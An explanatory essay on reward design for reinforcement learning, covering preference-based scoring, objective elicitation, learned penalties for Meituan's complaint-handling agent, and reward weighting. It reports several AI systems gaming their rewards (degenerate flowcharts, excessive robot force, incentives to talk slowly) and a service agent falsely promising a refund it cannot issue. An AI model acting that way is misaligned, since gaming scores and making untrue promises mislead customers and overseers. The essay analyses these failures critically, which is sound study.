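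To test whether the score helps in practice, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water. Participants picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65 percent of the time without the score, 93 percent with it, and 95 percent when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. They also found the work less demanding with the score. They seemed to finish faster, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times did not include the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

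Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated spacecraft landing in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time if the practitioner had seen the score and 20 percent if not. With only six practitioners in one group and five in the other, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Those who saw the score still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't.

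If the person's stated preferences are wrong, a reward that copies them perfectly still scores 1. If a delivery manager who has never seen the accident figures ranks the fastest drivers first, the score will steer the designer toward a reward for speeding. The 2025 paper acknowledges that mistaken preferences could mislead designers, but its experiment couldn't measure how much, because the "expert" ranking came from the task's true measure of success and so was always correct.

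The 2026 paper offers a partial fix. Its method trains a reward automatically to maximise a smooth version of the score, and the paper proves that under certain conditions, random mistakes in the preferences don't change the best reward. For a choice between two options, the person must be right more than half the time on every pair. The guarantee covers a tired manager who sometimes clicks on the wrong video, but not one who consistently prefers the speeding driver.

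In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), an AI model supplies most of the preferences. A language model writes candidate rewards for a racing game, and a second model watches the trained cars in pairs and picks the better one. From the second round on, the system uses earlier choices to discard badly aligned rewards before training, which saves a lot of computing. After each round, a person watches the best car and comments on it. The resulting cars were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level system whose reward took experts a long time to design, but their quality depends on whether the second model recognises good driving.

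## A 2026 procedure for getting objectives and weights from non-experts

All eight driving teams that described their work to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward the same way. In August 2026, Shi and Knox proposed a more orderly procedure for non-experts.

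### What goes wrong with trial and error

Booth and colleagues studied a small game on a grid, with food in one corner and water in another. A game lasts 200 steps, and the player scores a point for each step on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this game assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

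The researchers trained systems on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the points the systems scored. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. With one reward function, systems scored at least four times as many points at 0.8 as at 0.99. So an engineer who adjusts a reward until the system behaves well may have found numbers that suit only one training set-up.

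Next, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to produce the best player they could. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best plan was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is loose because they may still have chosen well for the algorithm they were using.

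Most of this tuning was unnecessary. The game's own score, 1 point for each step without hunger, would have worked as a reward with every available algorithm, but 97 percent of participants used a more elaborate reward.

People chose the wrong rewards mainly because they judged each situation separately, by how good it seemed, and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. The best plan under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. Drinking earns 0.3 a step, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 a step. The support centre that pays $1 for every answered call and $20 for every solved problem has the same trouble.

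This is one toy game with a correct score to check against. A business seldom has such a score, so it may not notice that its reward is wrong.

### Asking why each goal matters

Shi and Knox begin with a method from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*. Keeney thought that people usually look at the available options first and work out what they want afterwards. He called this order "backward" in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review.

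The designer lists every goal anyone can think of and asks why each one matters, then asks the same about the answers. The questions stop at things people want for their own sake, which Keeney called fundamental objectives. Everything else is a means. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both turn into "minimise time". The designer then attaches at least one measurable outcome to each fundamental objective. For "cut costs and keep service good" at the imaginary support centre, the result might be:

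| What managers say first | Why it matters | Measurable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Employ fewer agents | The firm spends less | Wages per hour |
| Pick up quickly | Callers lose less time | Minutes waited, including by callers who give up |
| Train the agents, don't rush callers | Callers get their problems solved | Problems that callers confirm as solved a week later |

Separating means from ends also prevents double counting. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, gives the example of a firm that double counts by scoring its plans for an oil pipeline on both accidents and deaths.

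It isn't obvious when to stop asking why an objective matters. A manager may say that solved problems matter because customers stay, and that customers matter because they bring in profit. The list then shrinks to profit, which is hard to connect to anything that happens during a phone call. According to a summary of *Value-Focused Thinking*, an end in one decision can be a means in another, so the stopping point depends on which decision the firm is making. Shi and Knox leave the stopping point to judgement.

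A worse problem is that people forget what they want. In three studies by Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008, *Generating Objectives*), participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant to them. They considered the missing objectives almost as important as those they had listed, and managers at a high-tech firm did no better. Asking "why?" can't fully solve this, because it leads only to objectives connected with something already on the list. If nobody at the support centre mentions customers' privacy, repeatedly asking why wages and waiting matter is unlikely to bring it up.

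In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), the same three researchers found two ways to get people to list more objectives without a drop in quality. One was to show them the names of general categories. The other was to warn them that important objectives were missing and challenge them to do better. A firm could easily add both to Shi and Knox's procedure.

### Choosing what to measure

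The list of outcomes is often longer than the designer wants, and some outcomes are expensive to measure. Shi and Knox therefore draw a graph of causes and effects and look for the cheapest set of measurements that accounts for everything on the list. In the graph below for the support centre, arrows run from causes to effects, and the numbers are invented annual costs of measuring each item, in thousands of dollars.

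```
agents on duty (1) ──────────────────────► wages (1)
agents on duty (1) + call length (1) ────► minutes waited (2)
call length (1) + agents' training (2) ──► problems solved (20)
```

An item counts as covered if the designer measures it, or if it has causes on the graph and all its direct causes are covered. The firm wants to cover wages, waiting and solved problems. Measuring these three directly costs 23, mostly for the follow-up survey. Measuring the three causes on the left costs 4 and covers the same outcomes, so the procedure selects the causes.

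Shi and Knox prove that a set of measurements covers the wanted outcomes if and only if it blocks every path to them from any item that has no causes. Choosing the measurements is therefore equivalent to finding the cheapest set of valves to close to stop water from getting through a network of pipes. Standard algorithms solve this problem quickly, even for large graphs.

But the proof is about covering a graph, and a reward that covers the right outcomes can still produce a bad plan. The support centre's reward would now be a weighted sum of agents on duty, call length and training. Since each agent adds the same amount to this sum, the plan with the highest reward employs either as few agents as possible or as many as possible. It would employ 14 agents, the best number when a minute of waiting cost $1, only if someone happened to set the limit at 14. If longer calls score higher because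 they usually solve more problems, the system can raise its score by making agents talk slowly, and the reward wouldn't fall even if they solved no problems.

So replacing outcomes with their causes invites gaming. It is also in tension with the first of Knox's checks on driving rewards, under which rewarding a way of driving instead of a result is a fault. Shi and Knox say their procedure reduces reward hacking by basing the reward on people's objectives rather than on intermediate behaviour, but this step can undo that advantage.

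The designer can correct this within the procedure, because an item's cost can reflect its quality as well as the expense of measuring it. Adding 30 to the cost of each cause that the system can manipulate directly makes the three outcomes themselves the lowest-cost cover, at 23. Shi and Knox also advise using several measures for an objective, chosen so that the system can score well on all of them only by doing roughly what the firm wants. To measure solved problems, the centre could combine the survey with a count of customers who ring back.

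Causes are still useful when an outcome comes too late to train on, as when customers leave months after a bad call. The designer then needs to know how strongly each cause affects the outcome, which the arrows don't show. Erlang's formula gives this for waiting times, and the reward could include the wait it predicts, but no such formula exists for solved problems. The graph may also lack a cause, such as faulty software, or contain a loop. At the support centre, for example, solved problems lead to fewer repeat calls, which leave agents more time to solve problems. Shi and Knox break loops by setting an order in time and deleting the arrow that runs against it.

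### Two questions about imaginary hours

Assume the firm has kept the three outcomes. It now needs weights, and managers find it hard to state them. They may find it easier to say which of two imaginary hours at the support centre they would rather have had:

| | Wages | Minutes waited | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question 1** | | | |
| Hour A | $400 | 150 | 70 |
| Hour B | $500 | 50 | 70 |
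| **Question 2** | | | |
| Hour C | $400 | 100 | 70 |
| Hour D | $500 | 100 | 80 |

Only the ratios between weights matter, so the designer can fix the weight of a dollar at 1. This leaves two unknowns, the dollar value of a minute's wait and the dollar value of a solved problem. Suppose the designer is sure that a minute is worth between $0 and $2, and a solved problem between $0 and $20. Every possible pair of values is then a point in a rectangle.

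A manager who prefers Hour B would pay $100 to save callers 100 minutes, so a minute must be worth at least $1. That answer rules out half of the rectangle. If the same manager prefers Hour C, ten more solved problems aren't worth $100, so a solved problem is worth at most $10.

| | Price of a minute | Price of a solved problem | Rectangle left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | $0 to $2 | $0 to $20 | 100% |
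| After choosing B over A | $1 to $2 | $0 to $20 | 50% |
| After choosing C over D | $1 to $2 | $0 to $10 | 25% |

Each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a straight line through the space of possible weights. The next question should split the remaining weights roughly in half, such as whether saving 100 minutes and solving ten more problems are together worth $200. Asking which of these two improvements the manager prefers would add nothing, because the manager has already valued the first at $100 or more and the second at $100 or less.

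The answer to question 1 also settles the staffing, because 14 agents is the best number at every remaining price. But hanging up on callers after ten seconds could still be the best policy if a solved problem is worth less than about $4, so a sensible designer would next ask what a solved problem is worth. Shi and Knox's method instead chooses questions that remove as much of the space as possible, whether or not the answer would change any decision.

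### How many questions it takes

Shi and Knox state that the number of questions is of order $n \log \kappa$, with

$$\kappa = \frac{nR}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $n$ is the number of terms in the reward, $R$ is the size of the initial range of the weights, and $\varepsilon$ is the error the designer will accept. The logarithm appears because each question removes a sizeable share of the remaining possibilities. Seven halvings narrow a range of width 1 to less than 0.01, and another three or four make it ten times narrower.

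With a range of 1, an error of 0.01 and a base-2 logarithm, the formula gives about 25 questions for three terms ($\kappa$ = 300), 77 for eight and 100 for ten. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the true numbers could be several times higher or lower. For comparison, one of the researchers in the spacecraft experiment by Muslimani and colleagues compared 148 pairs of video clips to supply the preferences for a reward with eight weights.

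The bound comes from earlier work on optimisation, but Shi and Knox prove that their second step finds the minimum-cost cover. Their paper reports no experiments, so they haven't shown that non-experts can carry out the procedure or that systems trained on the resulting rewards behave well.

### Answers that are wrong or don't fit a straight line

The guarantee also requires every answer to be correct. Suppose a manager really values a minute of waiting at 30 cents, which calls for 12 agents, but picks Hour B by accident. The method then rules out every price below $1, so later answers can't bring the estimate below that, and the centre ends up with 14 agents. If a person gets one answer in twenty wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 25 questions is 72 percent. An early mistake can spoil the result, but late ones do less damage because most of the possible weights have already been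 ruled out.

Shi and Knox describe their method as free of conflicts, and it is in the sense that it never asks a question whose answer already follows from earlier ones. But this also means that if the manager answers a question wrongly, they get no chance to contradict that answer later.

The same feature can hide a preference that no weighted sum fits, such as a minimum standard. Suppose a manager would pay $30 an hour to raise the share of calls answered within 20 seconds from 70 to 80 percent, but not to raise it from 80 to 90. In a weighted sum, a ten-point gain is worth the same at any starting level, so the method skips the second question after the first is answered. Shi and Knox allow curved terms in the reward, but the designer has to know beforehand that they are needed. Asking a few deliberately redundant questions would take little effort and help find both mistakes and curved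 preferences.

### Preference learning that allows for mistakes

The usual alternative treats each answer as evidence instead of proof. In the Bradley–Terry model, which is standard in training language models on human feedback, the probability that a person prefers A to B depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If the rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50 percent. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, 95 percent. As *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains, the model allows for inconsistent answers, especially when two options are nearly equal. The computer then looks for the weights that make the full set of answers most probable.

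Suppose the manager picked Hour B by accident, and $25 is one unit of reward. At a true price of 30 cents a minute, Hour B is $70 worse than Hour A, so the model gives this choice a probability of 6 percent. At $1.20 a minute, the probability is 69 percent, so the choice favours the higher price by 12 to 1. If the manager later refuses to pay $50 for the same saving in time, that answer favours 30 cents by 12 to 1 and cancels the effect of the mistake.

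This tolerance requires extra questions and an assumption about how people make mistakes. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, which Knox co-wrote with Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, tests a version that allows for mistakes, using 2,000 answers, and one that doesn't, using 1,000. Both numbers are far more questions than any manager would answer. Two language models, one playing the firm and the other a facilitator, first jointly choose what to measure. The method then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two respects, like those in the two questions about the support centre.

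The answers in these experiments came from a known reward function or a language model given a description of the goals, not from people. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether people can judge imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible. The same doubt applies to Shi and Knox's method, which also uses invented comparisons.

### Language models that write the reward

A firm could skip the questions and ask a language model to turn its description into code. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* compared the two approaches on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, on which a perfect match scores 1. For an insulin reward that put health first, the function a model wrote directly from a realistic description scored 0.27. When a model used the same description to answer preference questions,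 the resulting reward scored 0.85. Asking questions worked better in most cases but worse on one of the traffic rewards. When the model wrote the function directly, a much more detailed description often worked no better than none. These results suggest that models, like managers, are better at choosing between two concrete results than at setting weights.

Other methods automate trial and error by having the model revise its code based on how the trained system behaves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a typical round, in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. The best one led to success in 89 percent of attempts and the worst in none. The model then revised the best one. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most of these rewards are weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted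 the coefficients.

The paper compares six published systems under the same conditions. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the other five systems were hard to tell apart. Of the 30 design choices tested, only four clearly helped, all of them simple, such as summarising the feedback or keeping the best version of the policy from each training run. However, most of the systems use the task's official score to choose between rewards, and a firm with such a score would already have solved most of its problem.

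In *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization* (2024), Tandon, Mishra and colleagues at Microsoft ask the client to list requirements and rank measures by importance. A language model then writes ten candidate rewards, and the system trains a policy on each. It drops policies that meet the requirements less than 70 percent of the time and uses the ranking to choose among the rest. On a database-tuning task and a simple balancing task, its policies met the requirements more often than those from Eureka, an earlier system. But with a 70 percent threshold, a policy for a support centre could miss the minimum standard in three hours out of ten and still pass.

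A high official score doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each had done its task and whether it had done it naturally. On the simple arm tasks, their ratings of success agreed fairly well with the official scores (correlation 0.78). On patient-care tasks, the correlation was only 0.36, partly because a video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. One robot scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Anyone who had asked why scratching an itch matters would probably have listed the patient's comfort as an objective, and a simulator can easily measure force.

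## Meituan's service agent: customer satisfaction within a compensation budget

Firms that can't say what a satisfied customer is worth often know how much they are willing to spend. They can set that amount as a limit and let training determine how much weight spending gets relative to satisfaction. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* for a language-model agent at Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company. The agent answers complaints about late, damaged or missing food. It can calm customers, ask questions, explain what happened or issue a voucher, but it can't refund money or send another meal.

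### A limit on vouchers

In words, the goal is to leave customers as satisfied as possible while issuing vouchers in at most 30 percent of conversations. Written as a constrained decision problem, it becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le\delta$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $J_R$ is the average total reward per conversation, $J_C$ is the average total cost and $\delta$ is the limit. A voucher counts as a cost of 1 and each conversation may include only one, so $J_C$ is the share of conversations with a voucher and $\delta$ is 0.3.

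An agent can't meet this limit just by knowing about it, because it handles one conversation at a time and doesn't see how many vouchers other customers have received. The training therefore puts a penalty $\lambda$ (lambda) on each voucher, which turns a limit on thousands of conversations into a price that applies within each one. For every reply, the agent earns

$$\text{satisfaction} + \text{service principles} - \lambda \times \text{voucher}$$

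where the last term is $\lambda$ if the agent issues a voucher in that reply and zero otherwise.

The satisfaction score comes from a second language model that plays the customer. Gao and colleagues built 43 customer profiles, from patient to hostile, using anonymised records of real conversations. They combined these with four kinds of demand, from insisting on a full refund to only wanting the problem acknowledged. When the conversation ends, the simulated customer gives a rating that depends on whether the agent resolved the complaint and on the customer's final mood. Every reply in the conversation receives the same rating.

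Another language model scores each reply separately on four written service principles, giving 0 for a violation, 0.5 for partial compliance and 1 for full compliance. The reply should suit the type of customer, fit the stage of the conversation, be short and truthful, and follow the company's rules on compensation. In one example, a customer angrily asks where the food is and the agent only apologizes. The reply scores 0.5 for suiting the customer and 1 on each of the last two principles, but 0 for fitting the stage, because the agent should have asked for details. If the four principles count equally, the reply's overall score is 0.63. Later the agent offers a voucher without checking who was at fault, and that reply scores 0.25.

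### How the penalty adjusts itself

Nobody at Meituan has to choose $\lambda$. It starts at zero, and after each batch of training conversations the software compares the share of vouchers with the limit. The penalty generally rises if the agent issued too many and falls if it issued fewer than allowed. Gao and colleagues adjust it with a PID controller, a device that engineers also use for cruise control in cars. It adds three terms to the current penalty:

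$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + K_P\,e + K_I \sum e + K_D\,\Delta e$$

The error $e$ is the share of vouchers minus the limit. The proportional term, $K_P\,e$, responds to the latest batch. The integral term adds up the errors of all batches so far, so even a small overspend has a growing effect if it persists. The derivative term responds to the change in the error since the previous batch, which slows the penalty's rise when spending is falling. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each response, and the software keeps the result between 0 and 5.

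Suppose the penalty is 0.40 and the constants are 2, 0.5 and 1. The agent issued vouchers in 36 percent of conversations in the first batch, and then in 40 percent and 28 percent. The second and third batches change the penalty as follows:

| Share of vouchers | Error | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.10 | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.04 | 0.72 |
| 28% | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.07 | −0.12 | 0.63 |

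If the satisfaction score runs from 0 to 1, a voucher that raises it by 0.5 is worth issuing at a penalty of 0.40 but not at 0.72. After the third batch, the integral term still pushes the penalty up because of the earlier overspending, but the other two terms outweigh it.

During training with a limit of 30 percent, the penalty spiked once early on, and the share of vouchers then settled at about 28 percent. With a limit of 20 percent, the agent later began to issue more vouchers again, and a second spike in the penalty brought the share back down.

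The formula penalizes only the reply in which the agent issues a voucher, while a strict solution would also penalize the earlier replies that led to it. In one of the paper's sample conversations, the agent offers a voucher in one reply and issues it in the next, so the offer is not penalized.

### Results with simulated customers

Gao and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They tested each agent three times on 80 simulated customers, played by a different language model from the one used in training. These are the results for the harder mix of customers:

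| Agent | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.96 | 76.7% |
| LongCat-Flash | 2.18 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 2.13 | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B trained to imitate good conversations | 2.00 | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with the full method | 2.74 | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B with the full method | 3.05 | 27.5% |

The larger trained agent stayed within the limit and achieved the highest customer satisfaction. The smaller one slightly exceeded the limit, and with the easier mix of customers it issued vouchers in 34.6 percent of conversations. The penalty adjusts only during training, so nothing corrects the agent if it serves different customers afterwards.

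Generosity didn't help the other models much. Most of the harder customers want a full refund and explicitly reject vouchers, so offering one does little to satisfy them. The comparison also favours the trained agents, whose training included thousands of similar conversations. The instructions printed in the paper call for a balance between satisfaction and cost but don't include the 30 percent limit, so a model given only these instructions had no information about it.

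To see what each part contributes, Gao and colleagues removed parts of the 7B agent's training:

| Training | Satisfaction | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.74 | 30.8% |
| No voucher penalty | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Fixed voucher penalty | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Service principles only | 2.42 | 41.2% |

Without the penalty, the agent exceeds the limit by almost nine percentage points, and its satisfaction score falls from 2.74 to 2.60. The drop must come from imperfect training or chance, because removing a limit can't lower the highest satisfaction an agent could reach. The agent also issues only half as many vouchers as the untrained model. One likely reason is that the service principles penalise vouchers that come too early, even when $\lambda$ is zero.

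The fixed penalty was evidently too high. Gao and colleagues conclude that fixed penalties lack flexibility, but they report only one, and a lower one might have come close to 30 percent. They also tried a simpler rule for updating the penalty. It ended at 34.5 percent, which they count as a failure, although their full method produced almost exactly the same figure with the easier customers.

### What the budget leaves open

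The paper doesn't say who should choose the 30 percent limit or how. The right figure depends on how many complaints are justified. If the company was at fault in 45 of 100 cases, an agent that stays within the limit must refuse compensation to at least 15 customers with justified complaints. The reward for satisfaction favours customers whose ratings a voucher will raise the most, rather than those with the strongest case for compensation. The service principles counteract this only to the extent that the judging model correctly identifies who was at fault.

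The limit also applies to the number of vouchers, not their value, so a large voucher counts the same as a small one. Other promises don't count toward it at all. In a conversation that Gao and colleagues present as a success, an angry customer refuses a voucher and demands a refund. The 7B agent replies that it will start the refund process immediately, although under its instructions it can't process refunds. The automatic judge gave the conversation 12 out of 12 for logic, even though its scoring rules deduct a point for promising a refund.

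This is also a reason to doubt the simulated customer's rating. The conversation ends before the customer can discover that no money is coming, whereas a real customer would complain again or order elsewhere. (The promise didn't help much here, since the rating was only 2 out of 5.) Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real customers may behave in ways the simulator doesn't capture, and that judging models may give higher ratings to certain styles of language. Using a different model for the test gives some protection against an agent that has only learned to get high ratings from one simulator. But both models simulate customers from the same set of profiles, and neither simulates whether those customers order again. Meituan could check the ratings by comparing them with repeat orders from real customers.

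Meituan could instead aim to issue the fewest vouchers that keep average satisfaction at 3 or above. For a given mix of customers, some satisfaction minimum would lead to the same agent as the 30 percent voucher limit, much as a price and a minimum standard can lead to the same staffing at the support centre. But the two can lead to different agents when conditions change and the company retrains. If storms delay thousands of meals, keeping the voucher limit holds down spending but leaves customers less satisfied, while keeping the satisfaction minimum requires the company to spend more.

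Setting a minimum for satisfaction also relies more heavily on the simulator. Meituan can count vouchers exactly, but if the simulated customers are too lenient, an agent could meet the minimum in training and fall well short of it with real people. Once the agent reaches the minimum, raising satisfaction further earns it no extra reward.

### Limits or hand-set penalties

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give three arguments against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements.

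There may be no fixed penalty that leads to the right plan. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, a system chooses an angle $x$ between 0 and 90 degrees to make $\cos x$ as small as possible, while $\sin x$ must not exceed a limit, say 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees. With a fixed penalty $c$, the system minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead. This sum equals 1 at 0 degrees and $c$ at 90 degrees, and at every angle in between it is higher than the smaller of the two. The system therefore always picks 0 or 90 degrees, just as a weighted sum at the support centre picks Plan A or Plan B and never Plan C. A simple learned penalty also fails here, because it never settles. Ramirez and colleagues get the right answer only by damping the changes in the penalty, using a controller similar to Meituan's.

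Even when a suitable penalty exists, engineers usually have to retrain the whole system for each value they try before they find it. In one case, a neural network had to be trained with at least half of its connections removed. Finding an acceptable fixed penalty took seven complete training runs, while a learned penalty can meet that requirement in one.

Ramirez and colleagues also compared fixed and learned penalties on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 fixed penalties. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 percent or below, and the other six pushed it to 75 percent or more. With a learned penalty, the engineer sets how fast the penalty changes. They tried the same 20 values for that speed, and 15 of them brought the average to 70 percent. The learned penalty also gave an accuracy of 84 percent,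 compared with 74 percent for the closest fixed one. They admit that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that works.

Their remaining reason is accountability. If Meituan raises its limit from 30 to 40 percent, everyone can see that it has relaxed the rule. An engineer might have the same effect by lowering a penalty from 0.6 to 0.4, but that change looks like routine technical tuning.

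These arguments apply only to real requirements, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend using penalties to express preferences. A voucher budget may well be a preference. If Meituan's managers would gladly accept 33 percent in return for much happier customers, a strict limit misrepresents what they want.

A limit can also be impossible to meet. An agent can always keep within a voucher limit by issuing none. But a minimum average satisfaction of 4 may be out of reach with the harder customers, since the best agent averaged only 3.05 with them. Without a cap, the penalty for missing that minimum would keep rising until it outweighed the rest of the reward, and the agent might give vouchers to nearly everyone. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a penalty that never stops growing is a useful warning of an impossible limit. With a cap like Meituan's, the penalty would instead stay at 5.

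Another objection is that Meituan's limit applies only on average. An agent that issues vouchers in 60 percent of conversations on Fridays and hardly any on Mondays can still meet it. That may be acceptable for a budget, but not for a rule such as "never give out another customer's address". For such rules, Ramirez and colleagues advise making violations impossible where the structure of the problem allows it. The rule of one voucher per conversation is a good candidate, because although Meituan's trained agents followed it in every test conversation, software that ignores a second voucher would guarantee it. Neither method helps with limits that nobody has listed, a problem familiar to operators of data-centre cooling.

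### Why reward weights don't work like dials

Meituan's controller works because it keeps measuring the share of vouchers and correcting the penalty. Engineers who set weights by hand usually assume that putting more weight on a goal will at least produce more of it. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested this assumption in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, using language models that turn written descriptions of business processes into flowcharts. Software gave each flowchart three scores from 0 to 1, for following the drawing rules, for readability and for how well it matched the correct flowchart. The reward was either the plain average of the three scores or an average that gave one score three times the weight of each of the others.

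They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Each started either from its general version or from a version already fine-tuned on flowcharts. The table shows each score under equal weights and then under triple weight for that same score:

| Score with triple weight | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, general | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing rules | 0.926 → 0.662 | 0.664 → 0.769 | 0.888 → 0.881 | 0.875 → 0.898 |
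| Readability | 0.934 → 0.813 | 0.885 → 0.929 | 0.923 → 0.946 | 0.920 → 0.938 |
| Match | 0.594 → 0.564 | 0.546 → 0.588 | 0.567 → 0.548 | 0.601 → 0.594 |

For the fine-tuned models, giving a score extra weight raised that score in only one case out of six. The fine-tuned Qwen model's flowcharts became more readable whichever score had extra weight, and most readable when it was the match score. Rombach and colleagues think this is because readability is the easiest score to raise, since a model only has to draw something simpler. In another test, they stopped penalising invalid flowcharts, and the Qwen model began drawing almost the same small flowchart for every description. It scored 0.964 for readability while following about 12 of the 16 drawing rules.

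They recommend equal weights as the default, but their results for the general models don't clearly support this. Giving an objective extra weight raised its score in five of six cases, and they tried no unequal weights milder than three to one. Chance may also explain much of the table, because they trained each combination only once. The general Llama model scored 0.664 and 0.839 for drawing rules under two separate programs for the same equal-weight reward, so an engineer can't rely on a single training run to learn what a weight does.

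Part of the problem is how these training methods use the reward. GRPO, which Meituan's agent builds on, scores several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting written music into programs, points out that when the reward is a weighted sum of several scores, the scores that vary most can dominate it, even if the others have a substantial weight.

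Suppose satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 within a group of conversations, and politeness scores have one of 0.02. With equal weights, differences in satisfaction count 15 times as much as differences in politeness. If the weight on politeness is tripled, satisfaction still counts five times as much. If all the answers become equally polite, politeness has no influence, whatever its weight.

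*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) proposes normalising each score separately before weighting and adding them. In its example, two answers are each graded on two pass-or-fail tests. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO gives them −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same values if the better answer passes both. The GDPO method gives −1.41 and +1.41 in that second case, so the model learns more from the answer that passes both tests.

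In five training runs with a small model learning to use software tools, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both correct calls and correct format. On competition mathematics with a length limit, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3 percent and kept more answers short. In related work on image captioning, *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that if training adds the scores first, all answers with the same weighted total get the same signal, however different their individual scores are.

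But that is a fault only if the weights are arbitrary. If the support centre prices a minute of waiting at $1, then $30 more in wages and 30 fewer minutes of waiting should cancel out. Normalising wages and waiting separately would make the price of a minute depend on how much each happened to vary within the group. It would also amplify meaningless differences, such as a judging model's random errors in scoring politeness. For Meituan's agent, normalising the voucher penalty separately would cancel $\lambda$, because the penalty's standard deviation grows in proportion to $\lambda$. The company would have to apply $\lambda$ afterwards, as GDPO does with its weights. It could still control the share of vouchers, but $\lambda$ would no longer set how much a voucher must raise satisfaction to be worth giving.

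Separate normalisation doesn't solve the problem of easy goals either. Liu and colleagues report that a model often concentrates on a goal that is much easier than the others, even when that goal has a low weight. They recommend rewarding the easy goal only when the harder one reaches a set level. A service agent might earn points for politeness only in conversations that the customer rates at 3 or above. In their experiments, this improved the more important goal more than giving it a larger weight did, and changing the weights afterwards had more of the intended effect. Choosing the level takes some care, because an agent that almost never reaches a rating of 3 would learn almost nothing about politeness.

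## Data-centre cooling: saving energy when the list of limits is never complete

Meituan's voucher limit can be written in one line, but operators of a large cooling plant work within dozens of limits that they have rarely had to write down. Google and its AI company DeepMind began using machine learning for cooling in the mid-2010s. Their papers describe the energy they saved and the trouble they had specifying what the system must not do.

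### Google's data centres

Servers heat the air. Fans blow the hot air past pipes of cold water, and chillers (large refrigeration machines) and cooling towers cool the water again. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that recommended settings for this equipment. The objective was a low power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure for the next hour, so the system could avoid settings that would break an operating limit.

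In tests at a live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 percent. The centre's overhead, the energy that doesn't go to computers, fell by 15 percent. If the PUE was 1.2 beforehand, this would lower it to 1.17 and save 2.5 percent of the total electricity.

Like cost per resolved ticket, PUE can improve while the firm does worse. Suppose the computers use 1,000 kW and cooling uses 200 kW, for a PUE of 1.2. If the system cuts cooling to 170 kW, the servers get warmer and their built-in fans may draw an extra 40 kW, which normally counts as computing power. Total use would then rise to 1,210 kW, but the PUE would fall to 1.16. Evans and Gao don't report this happening, and their temperature limits would restrict the effect.

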